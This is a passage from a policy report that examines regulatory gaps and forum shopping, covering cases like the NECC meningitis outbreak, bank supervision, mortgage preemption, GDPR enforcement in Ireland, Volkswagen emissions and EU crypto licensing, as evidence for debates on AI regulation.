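The evidence is weakest for the claim that issuers left the United States. If many had left, North America should have lost ground to other regions, but the same calculation for North America gives a small relative increase of about 1.3 offerings a month. Much of Europe's growth may have come from new European companies, or from offerings that would otherwise have started in the United States. The data cannot distinguish these explanations. Sharma and colleagues say that other events could have contributed and that they cannot establish cause.

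The study usually assigned each offering to the country where the issuer had registered. A company could therefore count as Swiss while its programmers stayed in California, so the study may partly measure changes of legal address. The legal address can still matter a great deal to an investor who loses money to a fraud, because it affects which authority can act.

### What makes an activity likely to move

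Whether a risky activity moves depends mostly on how portable it is. A token issuer can register a company in another country in days, and Uber could drive its test cars onto a truck. Coal plants and chemical works cannot move so easily, so rules affect them mainly when owners choose where to build or expand. Research is in between. Gilbert could fly to England with his samples, but he needed a specialised building there, and the journey put the experiment at risk.

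An activity is also more likely to move if its customers don't need it to be nearby. Investors can buy a token from anywhere. A company testing a car has few customers to lose by moving, while one selling rides must operate in its passengers' cities. Even within a single company, development is therefore easier to move than sales or service. For the same reason, a rule on products sold in a large market is harder to escape than a rule on where a company does its research. Frontier AI companies fall between these extremes because their software is easy to copy but their data centres are hard to move.

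A ban, or a requirement that almost no available facility can meet, gives people a stronger reason to leave than an inspection fee or a duty to publish reports. Most of the Cambridge biologists could wait out a temporary moratorium on part of their work, but Gilbert could not do his insulin experiment in the United States. If the government had made a P4 laboratory available to him, he would have had little reason to go to England, and American officials could have supervised the work.

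Penalties discourage moves if the person or company still needs something from the authority it is leaving. Cline needed federal research money, and Waymo needed continued access to Californian roads. Uber risked no comparable Californian privilege by testing in Arizona. A government with a large market or research budget can therefore influence conduct beyond its borders, but only among those who want to sell there or need its money.

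None of this shows that an activity will become more dangerous when it moves. Gilbert moved to stricter containment and Cline to weaker scrutiny, though both would count equally as departures. How much activity moves also varies a great deal. In the statistical studies, companies responded to differences in regulation, but usually by shifting some new investment or sites, and no study found a whole industry leaving. That is reassuring for ordinary pollution, where moving a twentieth of the activity moves roughly a twentieth of the harm. It is much less reassuring for work in which a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe, because one departure might be enough.

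## Do federal and state regulators leave holes between them?

A dangerous activity can escape supervision without moving if each authority that could stop it leaves the job to another. Federal and state regulators have long shared supervision of drug compounding, banking and radioactive materials. Their records in these fields help test two claims from the dispute over AI: that a single accountable regulator does better, and that a second regulator catches what the first misses.

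### A pharmacy that worked like a factory

Compounding means preparing a drug to order for one patient, for instance by leaving out a dye the patient is allergic to. State pharmacy boards license the pharmacists who do this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug manufacturers, which must register, obtain approval for each new drug and follow federal production standards. By the early 1990s some pharmacies were making drugs in quantities well beyond what pharmacists had traditionally compounded.

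In 1997 Congress tried to clarify the law with section 503A, which exempted compounded drugs from federal approval and production standards if a pharmacist made them for an identified patient with a prescription and did not advertise them. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising restrictions in 2002 on free-speech grounds but did not decide whether the rest of the section survived. An appeals court covering the western states had already held that the whole section was invalid. In 2008 the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the rest was still valid.

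The FDA therefore followed its own non-binding guidance in the West, section 503A in the three southern states, and both everywhere else. *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found a more basic disagreement. Everyone accepted that states regulate pharmacies and the FDA regulates manufacturers, but they disagreed about whether a company that made drugs in bulk without prescriptions and sold them across state lines was a pharmacy or a manufacturer.

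The New England Compounding Center (NECC), in Framingham, Massachusetts, was such a company. Between May and August 2012 it made more than 17,000 doses of an injectable steroid from batches contaminated with fungus and shipped them to customers in 23 states. About 14,000 patients received injections. The CDC, the federal public health agency, counted 753 infected patients, including one who developed meningitis 26 months after the injection. GAO reported more than 60 deaths.

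### What each regulator knew

The Senate health committee (HELP) staff report *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012) traces ten years of warnings. In 2002 the FDA learned that at least two patients had gone to the hospital with meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid that caused the 2012 outbreak. The FDA tested 16 vials from the place where the patients had fallen ill and found bacteria in five.

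On 5 February 2003, FDA and Massachusetts officials met to agree on a strategy. They classed NECC as a compounder and decided that the state was better placed to act, according to the FDA's minutes, *February 5, 2003 Meeting with Massachusetts Board of Pharmacy* (Joyce and Lookabaugh, 2003). Massachusetts could not fine pharmacists, but it could suspend or revoke a licence. The FDA's inspection report that month recommended that the agency seek a court order against the company if the state was unwilling to act.

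The state board took until September 2004 to vote for a public reprimand and probation. NECC's lawyer asked for private discipline instead, warning that a reprimand would lead other states to investigate. In January 2006 the board accepted a settlement it called non-disciplinary and did not report it to the national association of pharmacy boards, so other states had no warning. NECC had to hire an outside evaluator, which judged the company largely compliant that April. Six days later, a jury convicted two of the evaluator's top executives of fraud in another case.

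The FDA did not check whether the state's response was adequate. It inspected NECC again in September 2004, over a different drug, and took more than two years to send a warning letter. In October 2008 it told the company it would verify the corrections at a future inspection, but did not go back until after the outbreak.

Colorado came closest to stopping NECC. In April 2011 the state's pharmacy board ordered the company to stop supplying Denver-area hospitals with drugs without patient prescriptions. Colorado did not tell Massachusetts about the order, and FDA staff, who received a copy, apparently did not either. In July 2012 Colorado inspectors found more NECC drugs and emailed photographic evidence to Massachusetts, while the company was still making the contaminated batches. The Massachusetts board's executive director did not act on the email and later lost the job.

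### Unclear law or unwillingness to act

In April 2013 a House subcommittee questioned the FDA about its failure to act. In the hearing record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2015), subcommittee chairman Tim Murphy, a Pennsylvania Republican, argued that the agency had all the power it needed, since it began inspecting compounders in large numbers after the outbreak although no law had changed. He also said the FDA had put enforcement against NECC and its sister company on hold in 2011 and 2012 while FDA lawyers revised a guidance document.

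In *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak*, her written statement to the hearing, FDA commissioner Hamburg (2013) conceded that the agency could be more aggressive under existing law. But she also described limits. Even during the new inspections, several pharmacies delayed or refused access to their records, and the FDA needed warrants in two cases. According to GAO, the FDA had to obtain 25 administrative warrants across all the products it regulates from 2002 to 2012, and 11 of them were for compounders.

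Murphy has the better case about NECC itself. FDA inspectors had repeatedly entered its building, and nobody disputed the agency's general authority over adulterated drugs. The inaction extended to other compounders. GAO counted 194 FDA inspections of compounders between 2002 and 2012, which led to at least 31 warning letters, but the FDA took no enforcement action against any of the recipients.

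Hamburg's argument is stronger for the industry as a whole, because compounders did not have to register with the FDA and the agency did not know who they were. *State of Disarray*, a congressional survey of state pharmacy boards by the Office of Edward J. Markey, found that only 13 boards could identify the pharmacies making sterile drugs. The average state had five inspectors for all its pharmacies. Some compounders had voluntarily registered with the FDA as manufacturers, and GAO heard that states left them alone because they believed the FDA was watching, but registration by itself did not prompt the FDA to inspect.

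The FDA, Massachusetts and Colorado had overlapping authority over NECC, but none had clear responsibility for it. All three knew that the company was breaking rules, so a fourth regulator with similar powers would probably have added little. None had a deadline for acting or a dependable way to pass findings to the others, and each could treat the company as mainly another regulator's problem.

Supporters of federal rules can fairly say that a company licensed to ship to at least 45 states needed a federal supervisor, since the Massachusetts board's failure harmed patients in 20 states. They have a harder time explaining why the federal agency did so little with what it knew. Defenders of state regulation can note that Colorado's inspectors found the violations on their own and that Tennessee's health department helped identify the outbreak. A federal law barring states from policing out-of-state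 compounders would have removed the regulator that tried hardest to stop NECC.

### The 2013 statute

Hamburg asked Congress to leave traditional compounding to the states and to apply federal standards to pharmacies that made sterile drugs before receiving a prescription, or without one, and shipped them across state lines. Congress responded in November 2013 with the Drug Quality and Security Act. The act deleted the advertising restrictions from section 503A, which put the rest of the section into force nationwide. It also created a category, the "outsourcing facility", for companies that compound sterile drugs in bulk.

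An outsourcing facility may supply hospitals without a prescription for each patient. In return, it must register with the FDA, follow federal production standards, accept inspections scheduled according to risk, and report its products and any serious patient harm. The act also requires the FDA to notify state boards when it learns that a compounder may be breaking the federal conditions, a duty that would have covered Colorado's complaint.

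But registration is voluntary. A pharmacy that does not register stays mainly under state supervision and may compound only for identified patients, apart from limited quantities made ahead of expected prescriptions. If it sells in bulk anyway, it violates federal law, but the FDA first has to find out. Pharmacies that comply with state law are still exempt from full inspection of their records. NECC's licence had required patient prescriptions, and the company ignored the requirement for years. The act made clear who supervises law-abiding bulk producers, but regulators still depended on inspections and tips to catch the others.

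Registration did not guarantee good information either. *Drug compounding regulation still murky* (2016) reports GAO's finding that, as of April 2016, 40 of the 59 registered facilities had not submitted some or all of their required reports. Clearly dividing federal and state responsibility was an improvement, but the FDA still had to get the required reports from facilities.

### Supervisors who take turns at the same bank

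It is usually hard to tell whether federal or state regulators are stricter, because they supervise different companies. Banking comes close to a controlled experiment because a state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The two take turns examining many of these banks at intervals fixed by law, so neither can choose to visit only in good or bad times. Both rate a bank's condition from 1, the soundest, to 5.

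*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks under the same rules, as they took turns on a set schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors upgraded more often, which undid some of those downgrades. Under federal supervision, banks also reported lower-quality assets and lower profits relative to their size, and held more capital against losses. Since the comparison was within the same bank and the schedule determined who supervised it, the differences probably came from the supervisors.

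Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more lenient regulators had higher bank failure rates and lower repayment of government assistance. This suggests that the federal examiners' concerns were often justified. The evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings because the examination schedule did not determine which states were lenient, and weak local economies could cause both lenient supervision and bank failures.

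The reasons for the leniency are also less certain than the leniency itself. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to the weight that state supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient with banks that might later hire them. In their 2012 working paper, they had written that industry influence over regulators could explain some of the variation between states.

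State supervisors disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve system. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers formal comments. The Federal Reserve connection is a fair reason for caution, especially since outsiders cannot easily check the confidential ratings, but it does not explain a gap this large.

There was no regulatory gap at these banks, because both supervisors had the power and the duty to examine them and, unlike the authorities overseeing NECC, had a schedule for doing so. More overlap would have added little, but reducing it could have done harm. Without the federal examiners, many banks would have kept overly favorable ratings for longer, and without the state examiners, the federal agencies would have needed more staff to visit as often.

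The study gives supporters of central rules good evidence that state officials go easier on local firms. A state that depends on frontier developers for jobs and taxes might do the same. Opponents of central rules can reply that the joint system corrected for state leniency, because a lenient rating lasted only until the next federal examination. The study cannot show how either supervisor would have behaved alone. State examiners may have been gentler because they knew a stricter federal examiner would follow, and that kind of relaxation can cancel the benefit of a second regulator.

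### When Washington displaced state lending laws

By the early 2000s, many states had passed laws against predatory lending, meaning mortgages on terms likely to make borrowers lose their savings or homes. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage lending. It substituted a general rule against lending based on a home's value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so researchers could compare them with the exempt lenders.

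*Partial deregulation and competition*, by Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, examined how national banks responded to their exemption from state predatory-lending laws. It compared the banks' lending in states that had such laws with their lending in states that didn't, where the exemption changed little. After 2004, national banks significantly increased their loans with prepayment penalties in the states with these laws. Prepayment penalties are fees for paying off a mortgage early, and they can trap a borrower in an expensive loan.

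Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar found the same for negative amortisation, in which the monthly payments do not cover the interest, so the debt grows, in an earlier draft titled *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015). Banks already performing poorly increased their complex mortgages the most.

Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015) report in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* that in counties where national banks held a larger share of the market, other lenders also offered riskier terms, to the extent that state law allowed. The preemption therefore changed the behaviour of companies that it did not cover.

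*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) compared mortgage defaults across states with different laws and lenders with different regulators. The data covered 2.5 million mortgages, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*. In states with predatory-lending laws, preempted lenders' loans were more likely to default if they were made after preemption than before it. Falling house prices alone could explain that, so the comparison with other lenders matters more. *Preemption Effect* (2010), a report on the same research, found that default risk on refinanced mortgages often rose faster at preempted lenders than at independent mortgage companies still subject to the stronger state laws.

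The harm from preemption took time to appear. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, estimate that preemption raised annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006. They associate the extra credit with a 3.3% rise in the annual growth rate of house prices and 2.2% more employment in local businesses that do not compete with distant producers. Both effects then reversed sharply. Late payments fell during the boom and rose in the bust. They probably fell because borrowers in difficulty could refinance or sell. A regulator that checked in 2005 would have seen more lending, more jobs and fewer late payments.

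None of these studies assigned laws or regulators at random. States that passed predatory-lending laws may have had different housing markets, and national banks differed from independent mortgage companies in more than their regulator. But the studies looked at loan terms, defaults and total lending in different ways, and their findings are consistent.

The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against predatory lending, reports in *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* that national banks' share of subprime lending (loans to borrowers with weak credit) rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in states where they had faced stricter laws. The share may have risen partly because many independent subprime lenders collapsed in 2007. These figures do not show that preemption, which exempted national banks from those state laws, caused the mortgage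 crisis, since other lenders still made four-fifths of the subprime loans in those states.

This was another gap in responsibility, but a federal limit on state regulation created it. The states policed specific loan terms until the OCC took away their power over national banks. The OCC could have imposed similar limits but chose a looser standard. Keeping the state laws in force would have helped, because they were restraining the loans that later went bad. Congress narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state consumer laws in 2010.

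This case is the best American evidence for opponents of a federal ceiling. Supporters of central rules can answer that the weak federal standard was to blame, and that a strict one would have protected borrowers in every state, including those that had never passed a predatory-lending law. That may be true, but the OCC did not set a strict standard, so the studies cannot test the claim. The lesson for the AI bills in Congress is to compare each state duty that a ceiling would remove with the federal duty that would replace it.

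### Fake companies and radioactive material

Regulation of radioactive materials overlaps much less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the use of sealed radioactive sources, which hospitals and industry use in many kinds of equipment. It transfers part of this authority to "agreement states" (37 in 2016) that show their programmes are effective and compatible with its own. Applicants normally deal with either the NRC or a state, and the division of duties is clear.

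GAO tested the system with fictitious companies. In October 2006, at the request of a Senate subcommittee, its investigators applied to the NRC for a licence to buy equipment containing radioactive sources, according to Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007). PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007) reports that they posed as West Virginia businessmen with only a post office box, a telephone number and a fax machine. The NRC granted the licence without visiting the company. The investigators altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them enough devices to contain, in total, a dangerous amount of radioactive material.

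The investigators had also applied to Maryland, an agreement state, but withdrew when officials there said they would visit the premises first. In this test the state had the better procedure. NRC (2007) replied that it had since begun visiting new applicants or requiring them to come in for an interview.

GAO tried again with three applications for a report it published in 2016. Two offices refused. The third, in an agreement state, granted a licence because, according to GAO, an official accepted the fictitious company's assurances without examining key aspects of the business. This time the procedure existed, but the official carried it out badly. The NRC responded by giving federal and state staff more training on conducting pre-licensing visits.

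A second regulator helps when a company has to satisfy both. Here, an applicant that failed at two offices needed approval only from a third. If each office wrongly approved 10% of fake companies, and their mistakes were independent, a fraudster who tried three offices would succeed about 27% of the time. Each additional office therefore adds risk, unless the offices share the names of rejected applicants or a second authority reviews each approval.

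The fake companies also exposed a trigger gap. International guidelines rank radioactive sources by danger, with category 1 the most dangerous. The NRC's national tracking system covered categories 1 and 2 but not category 3. With its state licence, GAO could buy several category 3 sources that together made up a category 2 quantity, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO Uncovers Lax NRC Security Measures*. No single purchase would have triggered national tracking, even though the total was large enough to require it. A rule that counted a buyer's total purchases could have closed this gap, but another licensing office would not have.

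It would also have helped to require sellers to confirm each licence by telephone with the authority that issued it. They would have caught the altered licence of 2007. This overlap is small and takes little work, because the seller checks one fact that the licensing office already knows. In 2022, after a further GAO investigation, NRC officials said they could order such calls immediately but did not think the danger justified it, HSToday reported. They planned to write a new regulation instead, which is a slower process.

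These cases give neither side of the preemption debate much support, since a federal office failed in 2007 and a state office in 2016. Supporters of central rules can fairly ask for one national record of licences and sales, while defenders of the states can cite Maryland's site visit, which the NRC might have copied sooner. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much harm to prevent. In 2007 the NRC compared the radiation from GAO's hypothetical bomb to a medical scan of the chest and stomach. GAO thinks the NRC should also count the social and economic damage from a dirty bomb. In 2024 it reported that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012.

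## What happens when firms can choose their regulator?

GAO's fictitious companies had to try one licensing office after another until an official made a mistake. In the European Union, honest companies can often legally choose which authority approves their product or supervises their business. National bodies apply the Union's common rules, and a decision by one of them holds in every member state, across a market of about 450 million people.

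This is useful because a carmaker doesn't need 27 approvals for the same model, and the Union doesn't need its own inspectors in 27 countries. But national authorities have much the same incentive to supervise loosely as an American state with a factory on its downwind border, because they keep the fees, jobs and taxes while most of the harm falls elsewhere. Malta, for example, has a little over half a million people, so if a crypto exchange licensed there had customers spread evenly across the Union, only about one in 800 would be Maltese.

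Some companies can choose their regulator more easily than others. A maker of cars or medical devices can seek approval from a body in another country without moving its factory. In data protection and crypto-assets, a company's supervisor depends on where it has its European base, so changing supervisor means moving at least some staff and legal responsibility.

### How a lead authority handles a case

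The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Under the directive it replaced, several national authorities could claim the same case and apply their own standards. *Deficient by Design* (Gentile and Lynskey, 2022) argues that this encouraged forum shopping and gave Europeans different protection depending on where they lived. The GDPR gives each cross-border case a lead authority, the regulator of the country where the company has its main European establishment.

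Suppose a woman in Vienna complains that a social network based in Dublin has misused her data.

1. She complains to the Austrian authority, which passes the case to the Irish one.
2. The Irish authority investigates and shares what it learns with Austria and any other country whose residents the case affects.
3. It sends those authorities a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object.
4. If Ireland rejects a well-reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The Board can overrule Ireland, normally by a two-thirds majority.
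5. Ireland then issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

Austria therefore has a real say over a decision Ireland has drafted, but much less influence over how long Ireland takes to draft one or what the investigation covers.

### Why so many cases go to Dublin

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft because their European headquarters are in Ireland, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, explains in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023). Most of them came long before the GDPR, for the country's low corporate tax and English-speaking workforce. They would probably have chosen Ireland even if every country enforced privacy law identically, so this is mostly not forum shopping.

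Later changes inside these companies are harder to judge. In January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million. It could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data processing in question. Google gave the Irish office that responsibility the next day, in a change it had already announced. The Dutch authority was investigating TikTok when the company gave its Irish office a similar role in 2020. The Dutch authority fined TikTok €750,000 for a violation that had already ended, but had to pass the rest of the case to the Irish authority. Both companies had ordinary business reasons to run their European operations from Ireland, but an internal reorganisation was enough to change who supervised them.

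Critics call Ireland's data protection regulator a bottleneck. By the end of 2020 it had claimed the lead in 196 cases and decided four, according to ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC’s Failure*, which cites a letter from Germany's federal data protection authority. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) counts only eight final decisions in large Irish investigations in the GDPR's first five years. It also reports that the Board had overruled Ireland in 67% of its decisions in such cases and demanded tougher action. (ICCL first published 75%, then corrected the figure after the Board reclassified a decision.) The Board had overruled only one other country, and had done so once.

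Ireland looks better when the count includes small cases. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) found that lead authorities across the Union had issued around 1,500 draft decisions by November 2023 and that the Board had settled only nine disputes over them, so more than 99% of drafts never needed a vote. But that total counts an unanswered request to delete an account the same as an inquiry into Facebook's advertising. In all nine disputes, the Board told the lead authority to change its draft.

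Ireland's data regulator also settles many complaints without a ruling. The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023) reports ICCL's finding that the regulator ended 83% of cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution". This suits someone who just wants a company to delete their data, but it does less for the company's other users, who may have the same problem and never complain.

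The dispute over Meta's advertising shows what the Board can do and how long it takes. Campaigners filed complaints on the GDPR's first day, in May 2018. In its draft decisions, Ireland's regulator accepted that Meta could justify personalised advertising by its contract with users. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022, four and a half years after the complaints, the Board ruled against the Irish analysis, as RTÉ recounts. The Board also told the Irish regulator to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, which the regulator considered beyond the Board's power. The regulator asked the EU's General Court to annul that instruction and lost in January 2025.

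Ireland's fines make it hard to argue that its regulator simply protects local companies. Ireland had imposed €2.8 billion of the €4.2 billion in GDPR fines that the European Commission counted in its 2024 report. By the end of 2025 the Irish total had reached €4.04 billion, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its largest fine that year was €530 million, against TikTok for sending European users' data to China, and the other authorities agreed to it without a Board vote. The fines are weaker evidence that Ireland is strict, since it supervises the richest companies and the Board pushed some of the fines up.

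Gentile and Lynskey blame the design of the system more than Irish attitudes, because it gives one authority an outsized role, or an outsized burden, whenever an industry gathers in one place. Money alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since ICCL found that Ireland's budget had become the fifth largest among Europe's data protection authorities. But the Irish authority had only 295 staff at the end of 2025, and they also had to handle more than 16,000 new cases that year, many of them purely Irish. A stricter country with the same concentration of companies might well have also had long delays.

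### Deadlines instead of a central regulator

Viviane Reding, the former EU justice commissioner who proposed the GDPR, came to favour a central regulator, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland is a ‘GDPR bottleneck’ that lets big tech off the hook*. In *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023) propose a narrower role for a new EU authority, which would take cases of "common European concern" and leave ordinary cross-border ones to national authorities.

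Lawmakers kept lead authorities but gave them deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation laying down additional procedural rules* (2025) gives a lead authority three months to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues and 15 months to produce a draft decision. In a complex case, the lead authority can extend the second deadline once, by up to a year. If Ireland took on such a case in April 2027, its draft might not appear until July 2029, and the other countries' formal objections would come after that.

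The early summary may matter more than the deadlines. If the authorities still disagree about what an investigation into a complaint should cover, the lead authority must ask the Board to decide before going further, whereas the authorities in the Meta case had that argument at the end.

Missing a deadline has limited consequences. A late decision is still valid, although *Cross-border processing complaints*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that lateness will count when someone argues that an authority failed to handle a complaint properly. If a lead authority extends its deadline and still misses it, another authority that had warned of an urgent need to act can take temporary measures in its own country. Authorities can already take emergency measures of this kind, as Norway did against Meta's advertising in 2023 before persuading the Board to order final measures.

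The regulation applies from 2 April 2027 (EDPB, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026), and only to cases that begin after that date (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*). So the only evidence so far about central control in data protection comes from the Board's votes. These votes have changed the outcome of important cases, but the Board has usually had to wait for a national draft before it could vote.

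### Volkswagen's approvals

A carmaker can choose its approving authority without moving its operations. Before selling a new model in the EU, it needs a "type approval" from one national authority, which is then valid throughout the EU. A testing company paid by the carmaker usually carries out or witnesses the tests. The Volkswagen Group obtained approvals for its diesel cars in Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom, which was then a member state.

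Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where each car followed the same pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's cars passed because their software detected this pattern and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars produced far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007, but the authorities had no routine test that would reveal one.

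The discovery came from the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars. The engineers fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit.

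California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company offered a recall to update the cars' software, but California tested the update and found it inadequate. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 the company admitted to the emissions cheating, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide, including 8.5 million in Europe.

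The European Commission's research centre had warned in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. But the Commission could not withdraw a car's approval, and other member states largely relied on the country that had granted it. After Volkswagen confessed, the approving countries were slow to punish it. In December 2016 the Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the UK for not applying their penalties to the company. This gap in responsibility was much like the one around NECC, the Massachusetts compounding pharmacy.

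The Volkswagen diesel case is weaker evidence about forum shopping. Volkswagen got many of its approvals in Germany, where it was one of the largest employers, so regulators' loyalty to a local company may have done more damage than the company's freedom to seek approval elsewhere. Having a single national approver did not prevent the fraud in the United States either, where the EPA and California approved the cars for years based on laboratory results. The American regulators did better afterwards because California had its own engineers and laboratory, and because together they could keep the next year's models off the market. They also faced less economic risk, since few American jobs depended on diesel cars.

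An EU regulation adopted in 2018 and applied from September 2020 centralised part of the car approval system. National authorities still grant the approvals, and carmakers can still choose among them, but each country must now test cars already on sale. It must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, or around 70 tests for Germany, which registers about 2.8 million new cars a year. The Commission can test cars itself, review how national authorities work, order recalls across the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car, which would have allowed a maximum fine of €255 billion for Volkswagen's 8.5 million European cars.

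Newer diesel cars emit much less on the road than those of 2015. Most of the improvement probably comes from a separate reform, the road test with portable instruments that the EU added to the approval process from 2017. A lenient authority does less harm when the test is hard to cheat. The Commission's new powers matter more for future kinds of fraud, which the test may not cover.

### A hip implant that should have failed

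The EU relied on "notified bodies", often private companies, to assess riskier medical devices. A certificate from one of these bodies let a manufacturer sell throughout the Union. In 2012, more than 70 of them were competing for customers.

That year, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the system with an invented hip implant. They based it on a metal hip that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide, and their paperwork said tests had shown that the implant released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. They took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the design passed as acceptable for use in patients. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that the approvals were provisional and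 came from bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic.

The reporters also found that the bodies competed for clients. Quotes for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, and some bodies advertised their speed and success rates. An official at the Czech body said it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients". A body in Hungary said its clients rarely if ever failed.

The reporters did not pick the 14 bodies at random, and most may have been careful. But a manufacturer needs only one certificate, so each additional body adds risk, as each additional licensing office did for radioactive materials. With the same 10% error rate, a manufacturer willing to try all 14 would succeed about 77% of the time. In practice it would do better, because it could start with the bodies that had a reputation for being easy.

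A certifier's strict reputation did not guarantee safety either. PIP, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a large and respected German body, certified its quality controls. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The United States has a single regulator for devices, the FDA, but it also cleared a metal hip that the manufacturer later recalled, under a procedure in which the FDA mainly checked whether a new device resembled older ones.

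Teams from several countries and the European Commission began to audit notified bodies together, and a 2017 law then required better clinical evidence and unannounced visits to manufacturers. The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* reports that tougher standards and cross-border audits helped cut the number of notified bodies from 81 to 56. The drop suggests that the audits had consequences, though some of the bodies that left may have been good small ones that couldn't afford the new requirements.

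The EU did not create a central agency to approve devices, and manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. Manufacturers waited longer for certificates because there were fewer bodies and each had more work. Lawmakers have postponed the full requirements for the riskiest older devices until the end of 2027, nearly 20 years after the Commission began the revision, so it's too early to say how well the reform protects patients. Submitting another fake implant for approval would be an inexpensive way to test whether the audits have changed what the weakest bodies will accept.

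### Crypto licences from Malta

Europe had no common rules for coin offerings when it gained many of them after the American crackdown of 2017. It now has the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Since the end of 2024, companies have needed a licence from one member state to run a crypto exchange or hold customers' tokens, and that licence lets them serve the whole Union. Existing companies had until July 2026 at the latest to get one, so many applied at the same time, to national authorities with very different amounts of experience.

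Malta issued some of the first licences, including several to large international exchanges. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators, had a committee of their staff review how Malta licensed one company. The committee published its findings on 10 July 2025. *ESMA Reviews Malta’s CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight* (Sikder, 2025) reports that Malta authorised the company while important issues remained unresolved. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the committee could not see why Malta had not used the licensing process to get key deficiencies fixed.

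A regulator has the most influence over a company before it grants a licence. Afterwards the company has customers across Europe, and withdrawing the licence could hurt them.

Malta's regulator read the review as good news, stressing in its response that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall and that Malta had introduced a similar national framework in 2018 (MFSA, 2025). PwC's *Malta sets the standard* (2025) notes that the review gave Malta full marks for its resources and supervisory arrangements, so a shortage of staff does not explain the lapse. The 2018 framework also gives companies an innocent reason to apply in Malta, since Maltese officials already knew the business. One flawed licence can't show whether Malta was attracting companies by being lenient. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025), the committee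 also advised every other national authority on what to examine before granting a licence, so it seems to have thought the risk extended beyond Malta.

In September 2025 the market regulators of France, Italy and Austria called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly, and the French regulator said it might refuse to accept some licences issued in other countries. In December the European Commission went further and proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto-asset service providers. Malta's regulator had already objected that centralising supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy.

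The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. It came less than a year after the licensing rules took effect, too early for supporters or opponents to show whether national supervision had worked or had harmed many customers. ESMA has some relevant experience because it has directly supervised credit rating agencies since 2011. But there are far fewer rating agencies than crypto companies, and ESMA would probably have to rely on national staff at first. Giving ESMA the power would immediately stop firms from choosing their supervisor, but ESMA would need longer to build the ability to supervise them well.

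### Choosing an AI sandbox

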